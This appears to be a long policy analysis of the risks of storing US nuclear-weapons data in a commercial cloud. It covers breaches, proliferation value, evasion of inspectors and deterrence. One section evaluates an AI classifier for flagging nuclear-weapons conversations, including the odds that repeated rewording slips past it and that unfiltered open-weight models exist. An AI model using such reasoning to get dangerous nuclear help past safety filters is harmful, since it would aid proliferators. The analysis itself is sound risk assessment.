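The switch to quantum-resistant encryption is going slowly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 agencies it examined had fully adopted a selected set of practices for the switch, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). New equipment for national security systems must use the newer encryption methods from 1 January 2027, and an executive order has moved the deadline for finishing the federal switch from 2035 to 2030, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports. NNSA opened its Amazon cloud six months before the rule on new equipment takes effect and has not said which methods protect the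 connections to it. Those connections matter because a shared cloud sends files between US states when a laboratory might otherwise have kept them in one building.

The new standards may also need replacing eventually. On 30 November Anthropic published a finding, unrelated to the weaknesses announced on 5 December, about the mathematics behind two of these standards. It said the method it had found posed no practical danger but left it somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several kinds of encryption, so that an opponent would have to break all of them. This seems well worth the extra resources for files that must stay secret for 40 years.

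### When the customer's own servers are the weak point

The companies' defenders can cite a breach in which the cloud was safer than customers' own servers. On 18 July 2025 hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into Energy Department systems, including some at NNSA. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that the flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's cloud version. The department said in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post that it was "minimally impacted" because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud and had good defences.

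A source told Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) that no sensitive or classified NNSA information was known to have been compromised. One victim of the hack was the Kansas City plant, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. Accounts of that break-in are all based on a report by the security news site CSO, but they differ on the details. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to 18 July, while Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* puts it in August and says the culprits could be Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China for the wider campaign. It released fixes on 19 July, too late to stop an attack on the 18th, but the plant could have installed them by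 August.

The case is good evidence that a government office isn't automatically safer running its own servers. It is weaker evidence for trusting the provider, since Microsoft wrote the faulty software. It also shows that servers in different places can fail at the same time, because customers around the world had separate machines with the same flaw.

### One large store or many small ones?

A big provider can hire better security staff than most laboratories, watch for attacks across many customers, and fix a flaw everywhere at once. But when its security fails, an intruder may reach far more data than at a single laboratory, as the theft of a single Microsoft key showed. The usual way to compare a provider with a laboratory is by expected loss, the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do.

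The numbers in this example are invented. Ten sites each hold one unit of secrets, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The alternative is one cloud that holds all ten units and has a 1% chance of a breach.

| | Ten separate sites | One cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 40% | 1% |
| Loss from each breach | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Expected loss per year | 0.5 units | 0.1 units |
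| Chance of losing everything in a year | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

On these numbers, the cloud is five times better on average but far more likely to lose everything. The separate sites' chance of total loss is tiny only if they fail independently. If they all run the same software, and a shared flaw opens every site in one year out of a hundred, their yearly chance of losing everything is also at least 1%.

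The cloud's advantage would disappear if its chance of a breach rose to 5%, which could happen because a single store of all the data attracts the most capable attackers. The advantage would also disappear if the whole archive were worth more than 50 units to a thief, five times the sum of its parts. That could happen if files from different sites reveal much more together than separately. If each site instead holds a complete warhead design, the first breach may do most of the damage, and having fewer breaches matters more than keeping each one small. Nobody has published real figures for NNSA's sites or Amazon's cloud, so the calculation can't show which is safer.

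It also assumes that the cloud replaces the old stores. If the laboratories keep their own copies, the expected loss is the sum of the losses from the cloud and the old stores, 0.6 units a year, which is more than with either arrangement alone. NNSA would need such copies to keep working without Amazon, so reducing its dependence on the company could increase the risk of theft. NNSA could limit this risk by keeping the copies offline and encrypted with separate keys. Inside the cloud, it could divide the files into compartments so that one stolen password opens only one project, although an intruder in the control plane might still be able to reach them all.

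## Would the data help anyone build a bomb?

Stolen nuclear data would help a government that already has bomb material, or the industry to make it, far more than it would help a terrorist group. A design is only one thing a weapons programme needs, and it has seldom been the hardest to get.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, lists what building a bomb requires: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a huge construction project, and a site for building and testing. Dennis calls the list incomplete. For judging a leak, the needs can be reduced to five: fissile material (the uranium or plutonium itself), a workable design, the skill to manufacture it, a way to check it by test explosion or simulation,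 and enough secrecy that no other government stops the work.

Material is usually the hardest of these to make and to hide. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium tend to be large or to give off detectable traces, whereas a small laboratory can assemble the weapon (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Inspectors therefore concentrate on material.

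### Which data would help whom

The table pairs each of the five kinds of nuclear data with three possible users. The entries are judgements, because no government has published an assessment of this sort.

| Kind of data | Terrorist group | New state programme | Nuclear state improving its arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead design and test data | Little use without material | Fewer failures once it has material | Very useful: better warheads and better simulations |
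| Force locations, readiness and command data | Might help it steal a finished weapon | Almost no use for building one | Helps it attack, not build |
| Enrichment and reprocessing know-how | Almost none, because it can't build the plants | Very useful: material sooner, at lower cost and perhaps in a smaller plant | Somewhat cheaper material |
| Reactor design and licensing files | Almost none | Some, if it wants a reactor to make plutonium or to train engineers | Little |
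| Plant security and safeguards records | Very useful: a way to steal material | Could help it hide a diversion | Little |

A terrorist group can't enrich uranium, so it would have to steal or buy its material. Guard routines and inventories at a site that stores highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium would be more useful to it than a warhead drawing, even though many such records are unclassified. Similar records from an ordinary power station would be much less useful, because the fuel there isn't suitable for a bomb without further processing.

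A nuclear state already has material, factories and designers, so it can use a stolen file at once. NNSA's administrator wrote in September 2026, in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, that the Genesis Mission would use classified datasets to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. If the data can help the United States do this, they could probably help a rival do some of it.

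Test results may be the most valuable part of the data. Weapons designers rely on large simulation codes and need real explosions to check them. According to Dennis, between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to confirm the codes' predictions rather than to try out a particular weapon. A state that no longer tests can't easily obtain such evidence. If test results helped an existing nuclear power, that would not be proliferation in the usual sense, because no new country would gain the bomb.

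### Skill that documents don't carry

People who doubt that a leak would matter much point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. Documents and computer files hold explicit knowledge. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb-making depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of their work.

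Their best-known case is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create the original. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the two sociologists, recounts that Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

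Dennis adds that when Lawrence Livermore opened in 1952 as the second US weapons laboratory, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. He also cites press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

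None of these cases shows the effect of skill alone. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by the war, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without Fuchs. Livermore's designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials. Pakistan's case comes closest, because it reportedly received both a design and material, but the evidence for that comes from the press.

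Interviews with weapons designers are more direct evidence. The designers told Mackenzie and Spinardi emphatically that computer codes did not remove the need for human judgement. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. But these designers were working on advanced weapons, and a country that wants one heavy, inefficient bomb can manage with less expertise.

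### A bomb design from the library

The Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore began in 1964, tested how much a country could work out from public sources. The laboratory asked three recent physics graduates with no weapons experience to design a bomb using unclassified literature and unclassified computing help. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions would not give anything away. By 1967 they had a design for a plutonium weapon.

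James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the order of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, published this account with the surviving reports. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

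The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about basic design can't keep a determined state from getting a design. It doesn't show that any three physicists could do the same. Frank said the participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also didn't build anything. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, stresses that a paper design is a small task compared with producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling the device without a fatal accident.

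The laboratory's cost estimate also suggests that producing the nuclear material was a bigger obstacle than designing the weapon. It put the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million in 1960s money, with running costs of about $10 million a year. The plants would need several hundred employees, while the design had needed three people.

In the declassified reports, government reviewers blacked out the list of public books and papers that the physicists had used. Such a list would evidently save a bomb-maker time, even if every item on it was in a library. Language models have been trained on much of the same literature and can pick out what is relevant, so they may already supply some of what the reviewers withheld.

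A terrorist group that managed to obtain material would have a lower standard to meet than a state. Mackenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore experimenters, later said that a terrorist group could do it if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources, but few groups fit that description.

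### What Khan's customers got from their files

The main reason to take a leak seriously is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took enrichment technology from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan developed a nuclear-weapons capability within ten years of his return, according to a think-tank study summarised by the Independent Institute. Khan then built a network that sold centrifuges, drawings and expertise to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Christopher Clary calls the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever" in a thesis quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*.

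Khan's associates had also begun to digitize their paper documents. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data from the Tinner family, Swiss suppliers to the network. A cheap memory stick holds many times that amount. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that the files contained weapon designs that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one inspectors had found in Libya. Copies of the network's digital designs turned up in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa, and nobody knows where else they went, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011). International inspectors warned in 2008 that the electronic form made the information easier to use and share, The Independent reported.

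How much Khan's customers gained depended heavily on what they could already do. Iran had engineers and a growing industry, and Khan's drawings and components let it skip many difficult steps in centrifuge research. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes Libya buying on a much larger scale, and the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya had also owned detailed documents on reprocessing plants since the mid-1980s. Yet Libya was still far from a weapon when it gave up trying, and it told inspectors that it had not even checked whether the weapon documents from Khan were credible.

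Iran was a capable buyer, but many of its early centrifuges broke apart, and its engineers took some time to discover that technicians had been handling the parts with bare hands. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) presents this as an example of tacit knowledge, and estimates that Iran lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work through the mistake. But the lesson fits in one sentence, so once somebody has written it down, the next programme can learn it by reading.

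That makes an archive of failures more valuable than blueprints. A weapons laboratory's files contain test reports, repair notes and arguments about what went wrong, and a model trained on them might learn to answer some questions that once required an experienced weapons scientist. Dennis himself observes that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. Copying DNA in a laboratory once took a technician with "golden hands", but a machine now does it. Files that drive a 3D printer capture more of the maker's skill than a drawing does, though a thief would still need the right printer and materials. NNSA opened its Amazon cloud partly for this kind of digital engineering.

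So the two positions differ more over how much time data save than over whether they can help. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge causes more early failures, higher costs and delays, but doesn't stop programmes. Khan's files reduced some of those problems for Iran. But his network also supplied hardware and advice, so its history can't show what the files would have achieved alone.

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so the most useful files are those on how to make it, and Khan sold mainly these. No company has announced that it holds centrifuge data for a customer, although the approval for NNSA's Amazon cloud appears to allow such data to be stored there. The civil projects closest to this kind of data are the fuel and recycling work in Prometheus and SHINE's tool for designing recycling plants.

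### Multiplying the odds

A simple product shows why a better design does little for someone who lacks material. To build a bomb, a group has to succeed at every step, so

P(bomb) = P(material) × P(design) × P(manufacture) × P(not stopped)

where each term is the chance of succeeding at that step after succeeding at the ones before it. The numbers below are invented. They give every group a 40% chance of manufacturing the device and a 50% chance that nobody stops it. A stolen design raises the chance of having one that works from 50% to 90%.

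| Who is trying | Chance of getting material | Chance of a bomb, own design | Chance of a bomb, stolen design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 1% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| New state programme | 20% | 2% | 3.6% |
| State with a stock of suitable material | 100% | 10% | 18% |

The stolen design multiplies everyone's chance of building a bomb by 1.8, which adds only 0.08 percentage points for the terrorist group and 8 points for the state with a stock of material. A perfect design would at most double the group's chance, while guaranteed access to material would multiply it by 100.

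Enrichment data change different factors in the product. Suppose they double the new state's chance of getting material to 40%, and also let it work faster and in a smaller building, which raises its chance of not being stopped to 60%. Its overall chance is then 4.8%, compared with 3.6% with the stolen design.

Real programmes are more complicated than this. A more efficient design might need less material, so the terms affect each other, and a state and a terrorist group are unlikely to be equally good at manufacturing. The product also leaves out time and the decision to try. A leak could influence that decision, because a government that had dismissed the bomb as too difficult might reconsider if it obtained most of the instructions.

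### Hiding a programme from inspectors

In the journal *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog model how AI might change the chance of building a nuclear weapon undetected. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build and conceal a bomb, such as AI models and 3D printing, and technologies that help others find it, such as satellites and automatic analysis of trade records. They give proliferators a starting score of 20 and detectors a starting score of 50.

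The proliferators' score, P, follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off towards 120. The detectors' score, D, rises only in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve inspections after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

It never falls below 10%. It is about 98% when the detectors are ten points ahead and about 12% when the proliferators are ten points ahead.

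The model also needs an estimate of how often states try to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced countries without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 5% a year combined. As a check, they count the secret efforts discovered since 1991. Excluding two that began before 1991, the rate is about 6% a year, though this count misses any programme that stayed hidden.

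The scenarios cover three speeds of technical progress, with and without a "moonshot" (large early investments in detection). They then add opportunism, where states try up to four times as often once the proliferators are far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Progress (doubling time) | Usual detection | Moonshot | Usual detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
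|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (36 months) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Without opportunism, the result depends almost entirely on how many years the proliferators spend in the lead. Each year in the lead adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts (5% of 90%), so ten years add at most 0.45. The proliferators take the lead after a little more than six years in the slowest scenario and after about one year in the fastest.

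Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can't cope with the fastest progress, largely because of the limits they chose for their model. The proliferators can approach 120, while the detectors never rise above 82 even with the moonshot. The result would be different if detectors could also double their abilities every seven months. Allison and Herzog say they offer the model as an aid to thinking, not as a forecast.

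Some of the calibration is also doubtful. The paper refers to inspectors' aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but its formula makes detection practically certain at the starting gap of 30 points. That is hard to reconcile with Iraq, where inspectors mostly missed a large secret programme before 1991. The paper also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its formula gives a reduction of about 6%, and its appendix reports similarly modest effects.

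The model counts attempts that escape detection, but has no term for a programme that stays hidden and fails technically, which is where tacit knowledge would matter. Allison and Herzog suspect that language models will make tacit knowledge less of a barrier by guiding inexperienced staff. Montgomery, who is more optimistic, expects states to struggle to absorb new technology. Allison and Herzog reply that people everywhere already use general-purpose AI, and compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of a military drone force. However, running an enrichment plant takes much more skill than using a chatbot.

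The model also doesn't treat leaked data separately, but its formula suggests when a leak would matter. Suppose stolen enrichment files were worth ten points to a proliferator. They would change almost nothing if detectors were 30 points ahead, but if detectors were only five points ahead, the chance of detection would fall from 89% to 21%. Nobody has measured what such files are worth or how large the gap is between detectors and proliferators. AI has advanced very quickly since the article appeared, but the score also covers factories and concealment, and a plant doesn't become harder to detect in proportion to AI's gains in mathematics.

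### A filter for nuclear questions

AI companies guard against helping bomb-makers by monitoring what people ask. The best-documented example is a classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA, based on NNSA's list of warning signs. It separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples, NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and they repeated the process.

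The test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

If the filter missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that means roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the filter missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

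Numbers this small leave wide margins. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of harmful prompts that the filter misses could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. For false alarms, suppose the true rate is f. The chance of seeing none in 80 harmless prompts is

(1 − f)^80

which stays above 5% until f reaches about 3.7%. The test therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. That would matter in practice, because dangerous conversations are rare. If 100,000 people had harmless nuclear conversations and ten had dangerous ones, the filter would probably catch nine or ten of the ten, but it might also flag up to 3,700 innocent people.

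Even these margins are too narrow, because the synthetic prompts differ from real ones. Anthropic found that real conversations were more complex. When news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the filter wrongly flagged some of their conversations, and the company corrected this with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The filter did catch Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The company has not explained whether it measured the final accuracy on fresh prompts or on ones it had already used to improve the filter, which would make the filter look more accurate than it is.

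A patient user could also keep rewording a question. If each version had an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 66% chance that at least one did. In reality the attempts would be too similar to be independent, and a run of flagged questions might get the account closed. At launch, though, the filter covered only part of Claude's traffic.

### Can a model do without the secrets?

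In her interview with Gault, Khlaaf argued that if Claude had never seen secret nuclear data, NNSA's tests could show only that the model lacked the knowledge, not that the testers had asked the right questions. A filter based on such tests, in her view, would therefore prove little. She also saw no scientific reason to expect a model to develop nuclear skills without further training. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the filter, consists of building defences before a risk arrives.

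Her criticism of the tests still has merit. The Claude models that NNSA tested are now several generations old, and the findings are still unpublished. If a model can't answer a dangerous question, testers can't learn which wording would have got an answer.

Her view of what a model can do without secret data looks weaker than it did in 2025. Since then, AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and unreleased ones have found the new weaknesses in internet cryptography. They couldn't have learned these answers in training, because nobody had found them yet. The Nth Country Experiment showed that capable people could work out a basic bomb design from public sources, so there is no good reason to assume that a capable model couldn't.

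AI's success in mathematics only partly carries over to weapons design, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a weapon depends on how unusual materials behave under extreme conditions. Much of that knowledge comes from experiments that only governments have done. A model without those measurements could produce a convincing but wrong design, and its user would have no safe or secret way to find out. The weapons laboratories are building Chandler because commercial models lack this data. Khlaaf is therefore probably still right about the finer details of modern warheads, but wrong if her argument extends to a simple first bomb.

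If so, a leaked file on basic design would now add less than before, because a good model might provide something similar. Test results, enrichment experience and manufacturing records would add more, because a model could combine them with what it can already work out. NNSA wants to train its own models on these last three kinds of data.

Anthropic's argument for acting early has held up better than the evidence it published. The accuracy figures date from August 2025 and describe a filter for much weaker models. A more capable model could help with dozens of engineering problems that each look harmless, and the tool that reviews conversations together helps only after the filter has flagged something. The filter covers only Claude, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it without a filter.

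NNSA could settle part of the dispute by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with a current model in place of the physicists, and having experienced designers judge the result on a classified network. It may already have done so. When Livermore briefed officials on the original, the only unclassified facts about it were that the physicists had used public sources and that they had succeeded.

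## Could it upset nuclear deterrence?

A leak could make war between nuclear powers more likely even if it never helped anyone build a bomb. Each power wants to be sure that its weapons would survive an attack and work afterwards, and wants its rivals to be sure of it too. Putting sensitive data in a company's cloud might weaken that confidence in five ways. An enemy could learn where the weapons are. Scientists could begin to doubt warheads that they can't test. A government could mistake an ordinary data theft for the start of an attack. An enemy could bomb the data centre. And even without a leak, a rival could become frightened of what AI is doing for the other side's weapons.

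### When launchers fail together

Suppose a country keeps 12 nuclear missiles on trucks and moves them around so that an enemy can't find them. A surprise attack would have a 20% chance of destroying each launcher. But the country also records every launcher's position in one shared dataset, and there is a 10% chance that the enemy is reading it. If so, the attack would have a 95% chance of destroying each launcher. These numbers are invented. The chance of losing all 12 is

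0.10 × 0.95^12 + 0.90 × 0.20^12 ≈ 0.054

or about 5%, nearly all of it from the case in which the data leaks.

Averaged over both cases, the attack has a 27.5% chance of destroying any given launcher. If the losses were independent at that rate, the chance of losing all 12 would be 0.275^12, or about 2 in 10 million. The shared dataset raises that chance by making the launchers fail together. The country loses 3.3 launchers on average in either calculation, so a planner who looked only at the average would miss the danger.

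Dividing the data helps a great deal, as the same numbers show:

| How the country stores the positions | Chance of losing all 12 |
|---|---|
| One dataset | 5.4% |
| Two datasets, six launchers in each | 0.5% |
| Four datasets, three launchers in each | 0.007% |
| No shared data, same average losses | 0.00002% |

This works only if a thief can't reach every dataset at once, for example through the cloud's control plane.

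The 95% figure assumes that the attacker has up-to-date positions, which favours the attacker. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres an hour later, though roads would narrow the search. The attacker would therefore need to keep reading the data, not just steal it once. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that hacking may allow such continuous tracking, which no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could provide. He adds that a country can defend itself by no longer tracking its own launchers once they have dispersed, or by feeding false positions to an intruder.

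Warhead design files contain no launcher positions, so stealing everything that NNSA probably keeps in its Amazon cloud would not expose a force in this way. The example also fits China, Russia or North Korea better than the United States, which has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles. Its land-based missiles are in silos whose locations are public. According to Acton, only the crew of a US ballistic missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so there is no central record of its position that could be stolen from a cloud company.

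Command data would be a more promising target in the American case. An attacker that knew how orders travel from the president to the crews might try to block them. Acton considers a perfect "kill switch" fanciful, because nuclear states probably have several communication systems and could improvise others given time. An attacker could hope at most for a delay, though even a short one might help it destroy more weapons on the ground.

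Even a government that only suspects a leak might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, for fear that hackers could jam them, or let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. Both steps would protect its ability to retaliate but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

An enemy could therefore use a provider's systems to expose a nuclear force only if they held live location or command data that the enemy could reach. Nobody has shown that any company holds such data. If one does, it is most likely through one of the Pentagon's classified deals with AI companies, but the public descriptions of those deals don't mention nuclear forces.

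### Warheads that nobody explodes

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992. To judge whether ageing warheads still work, its scientists take some of them apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and compare the results with simulations. They check the simulations against measurements from more than 1,000 past tests. CSIS notes that the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan can model nuclear reactions, how materials decay and weapons effects, and that AI could help such simulations reveal weaknesses in the stockpile early. Topwar's *ИИ на службе ядерного арсенала*, an April 2026 article on a Russian website for military enthusiasts, also says the stored data is critically important because the explosions have stopped.

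Someone who altered that data could mislead the engineers who vouch for the weapons. If the engineers later discovered the change, they might have to reconsider every conclusion that relied on the altered file. All US warheads contain plutonium, so one corrupted dataset on how plutonium ages could cast doubt on several types of warhead at once.

Stealing data without altering it could do a different kind of harm. A stolen report might reveal that American scientists were worried about a particular warhead. The thief's government might then take the threat of retaliation less seriously, even if the scientists later decided the warhead was fine.

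Altering a file doesn't alter a warhead that is already on a missile. The damage would come slowly, through bad decisions about repairs and replacements, and engineers would have years to notice that the parts didn't match the records. The threat of retaliation can also deter an attack even when many warheads might fail. Suppose 100 warheads survive an attack and engineers lower their estimate of each one's chance of working from 95% to 70%. The enemy should still expect 70 nuclear explosions. The same doubt would be much more serious for a country planning to strike first. Even with perfect aim, if it fired one warhead at each of 100 enemy silos, it would expect to leave 30 missiles intact instead of five. Less confidence in warheads could therefore make a first strike less tempting.

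Los Alamos and Livermore provide some further protection by reviewing each other's work. A shared cloud could weaken this protection if both laboratories relied on the same copy of the data, since two careful teams can reach the same wrong answer from the same false measurement. Each laboratory could guard against this fairly cheaply by keeping its own protected copy of the original test records.

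The most serious result would be a return to explosive testing, which other countries might copy. Restraint on testing has already weakened, for reasons unrelated to corrupted data or AI companies. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test and said that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis", as China Daily (2026) reported. China called the accusation unfounded. The United States also announced that it would no longer unilaterally follow the zero-yield standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A Chinese defence spokesman, quoted in another report by China Daily (2026), replied that the United States had become the greatest source of uncertainty for the nuclear order. There is no public example of anyone tampering with a weapons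 laboratory's simulations, so this danger remains hypothetical.

### A theft that looks like an attack

Militaries often use the same satellites, radars and communication lines for nuclear and conventional operations, a kind of overlap that specialists call entanglement. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons were increasingly able to threaten this equipment, even in space or far from the fighting. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's command systems just to win the conventional battle. Such an attack would also weaken the enemy's control of its nuclear forces, as Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) explains, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The idea goes back to the Cold War. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists *Inadvertent Escalation*, a 1991 book by the political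 scientist Barry Posen, among the most important works on it.

Computer networks make such mistakes easier. To prepare for most cyberattacks, intruders must get into a network, learn how it works and leave themselves a way back in. Spies do much the same. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) points out that the network's operator often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack, and that a government might strike first because it thinks an attack is about to begin. Acton adds that even a program that can only copy files isn't very reassuring, because whoever got it in could use the same security hole for something worse. Working out what a piece of malicious code is for can also take longer than a crisis allows.

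CSIS applies this reasoning to the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies. Foreign governments already try to steal AI companies' model weights and training data, for reasons that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If a company develops or trains its models next to weapons research, a thief looking for the weights may end up in a network that also supports nuclear work. The sequence would be:

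1. A foreign intelligence service breaks into a laboratory's computers to copy an unreleased AI model.
2. The laboratory finds the intruders but can't quickly establish what they wanted.
3. Officials see that the same computers support weapons research and suspect preparation for an attack on the nuclear arsenal.
4. The government retaliates more harshly than it would for commercial theft, or puts its forces on alert, and the other side responds in turn.

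The misunderstanding could happen even if the intruders took no nuclear data, so encrypting the weapons files wouldn't prevent it. That makes the CSIS argument more troubling than a simple fear of leaks.

Officials could also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. Acton uses the case to show how a third party could push two hostile governments closer to war without meaning to. Criminals as well as governments value AI models highly, so having one on a weapons laboratory's network might attract more such third parties.

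The comparison between laboratories and command networks is imperfect, though, because Acton is chiefly concerned with systems that detect attacks and transmit launch orders. A weapons laboratory does neither, so an intruder who shut down Venado would not prevent any missile launch. Officials could spend several days investigating a break-in at Los Alamos, but they might have only minutes to decide what a failing early-warning system meant. Sandia might be an exception. CSIS reports that researchers there are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, and an intrusion into that work could look much more threatening.

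Experience so far is mildly reassuring. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued during President Trump's first term that cyber operations had not led to escalation, although it feared that a more aggressive US policy could change this. Foreign hackers have since broken into unclassified NNSA systems at least once, and no military confrontation followed. But that was in peacetime, when officials had time to investigate. Acton's argument is about a crisis, and there have been too few crises between nuclear powers in the age of cloud computing to test it. CSIS also sees a possible benefit, since a thief who knows that a laboratory network is connected with nuclear work may decide that stealing the AI model isn't worth the risk.

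### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against a public cloud. Four days later, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

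Amazon's usual protections were inadequate in Bahrain. Its guards, fences and cameras are there to stop intruders, not missiles. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that the company divides each of its cloud regions into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone loses power, the others can take over, but in April disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones.

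Customers who had moved their data elsewhere did much better. Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone* reported that most customers had left Bahrain before the region failed. In July, Iran said it had hit the Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles, in response to an alleged US strike on a nuclear power plant under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the customers had already left.

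Nobody has shown that Iran hit any military data, let alone nuclear data. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, which is an odd reason for a strike. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel was using the buildings for military work, and concludes that the attacks were mostly a message to supporters of US military power. Iran may also have wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies, or to disrupt daily life. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says that US rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises. NNSA's weapons data is therefore very unlikely to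 have been in the Gulf.

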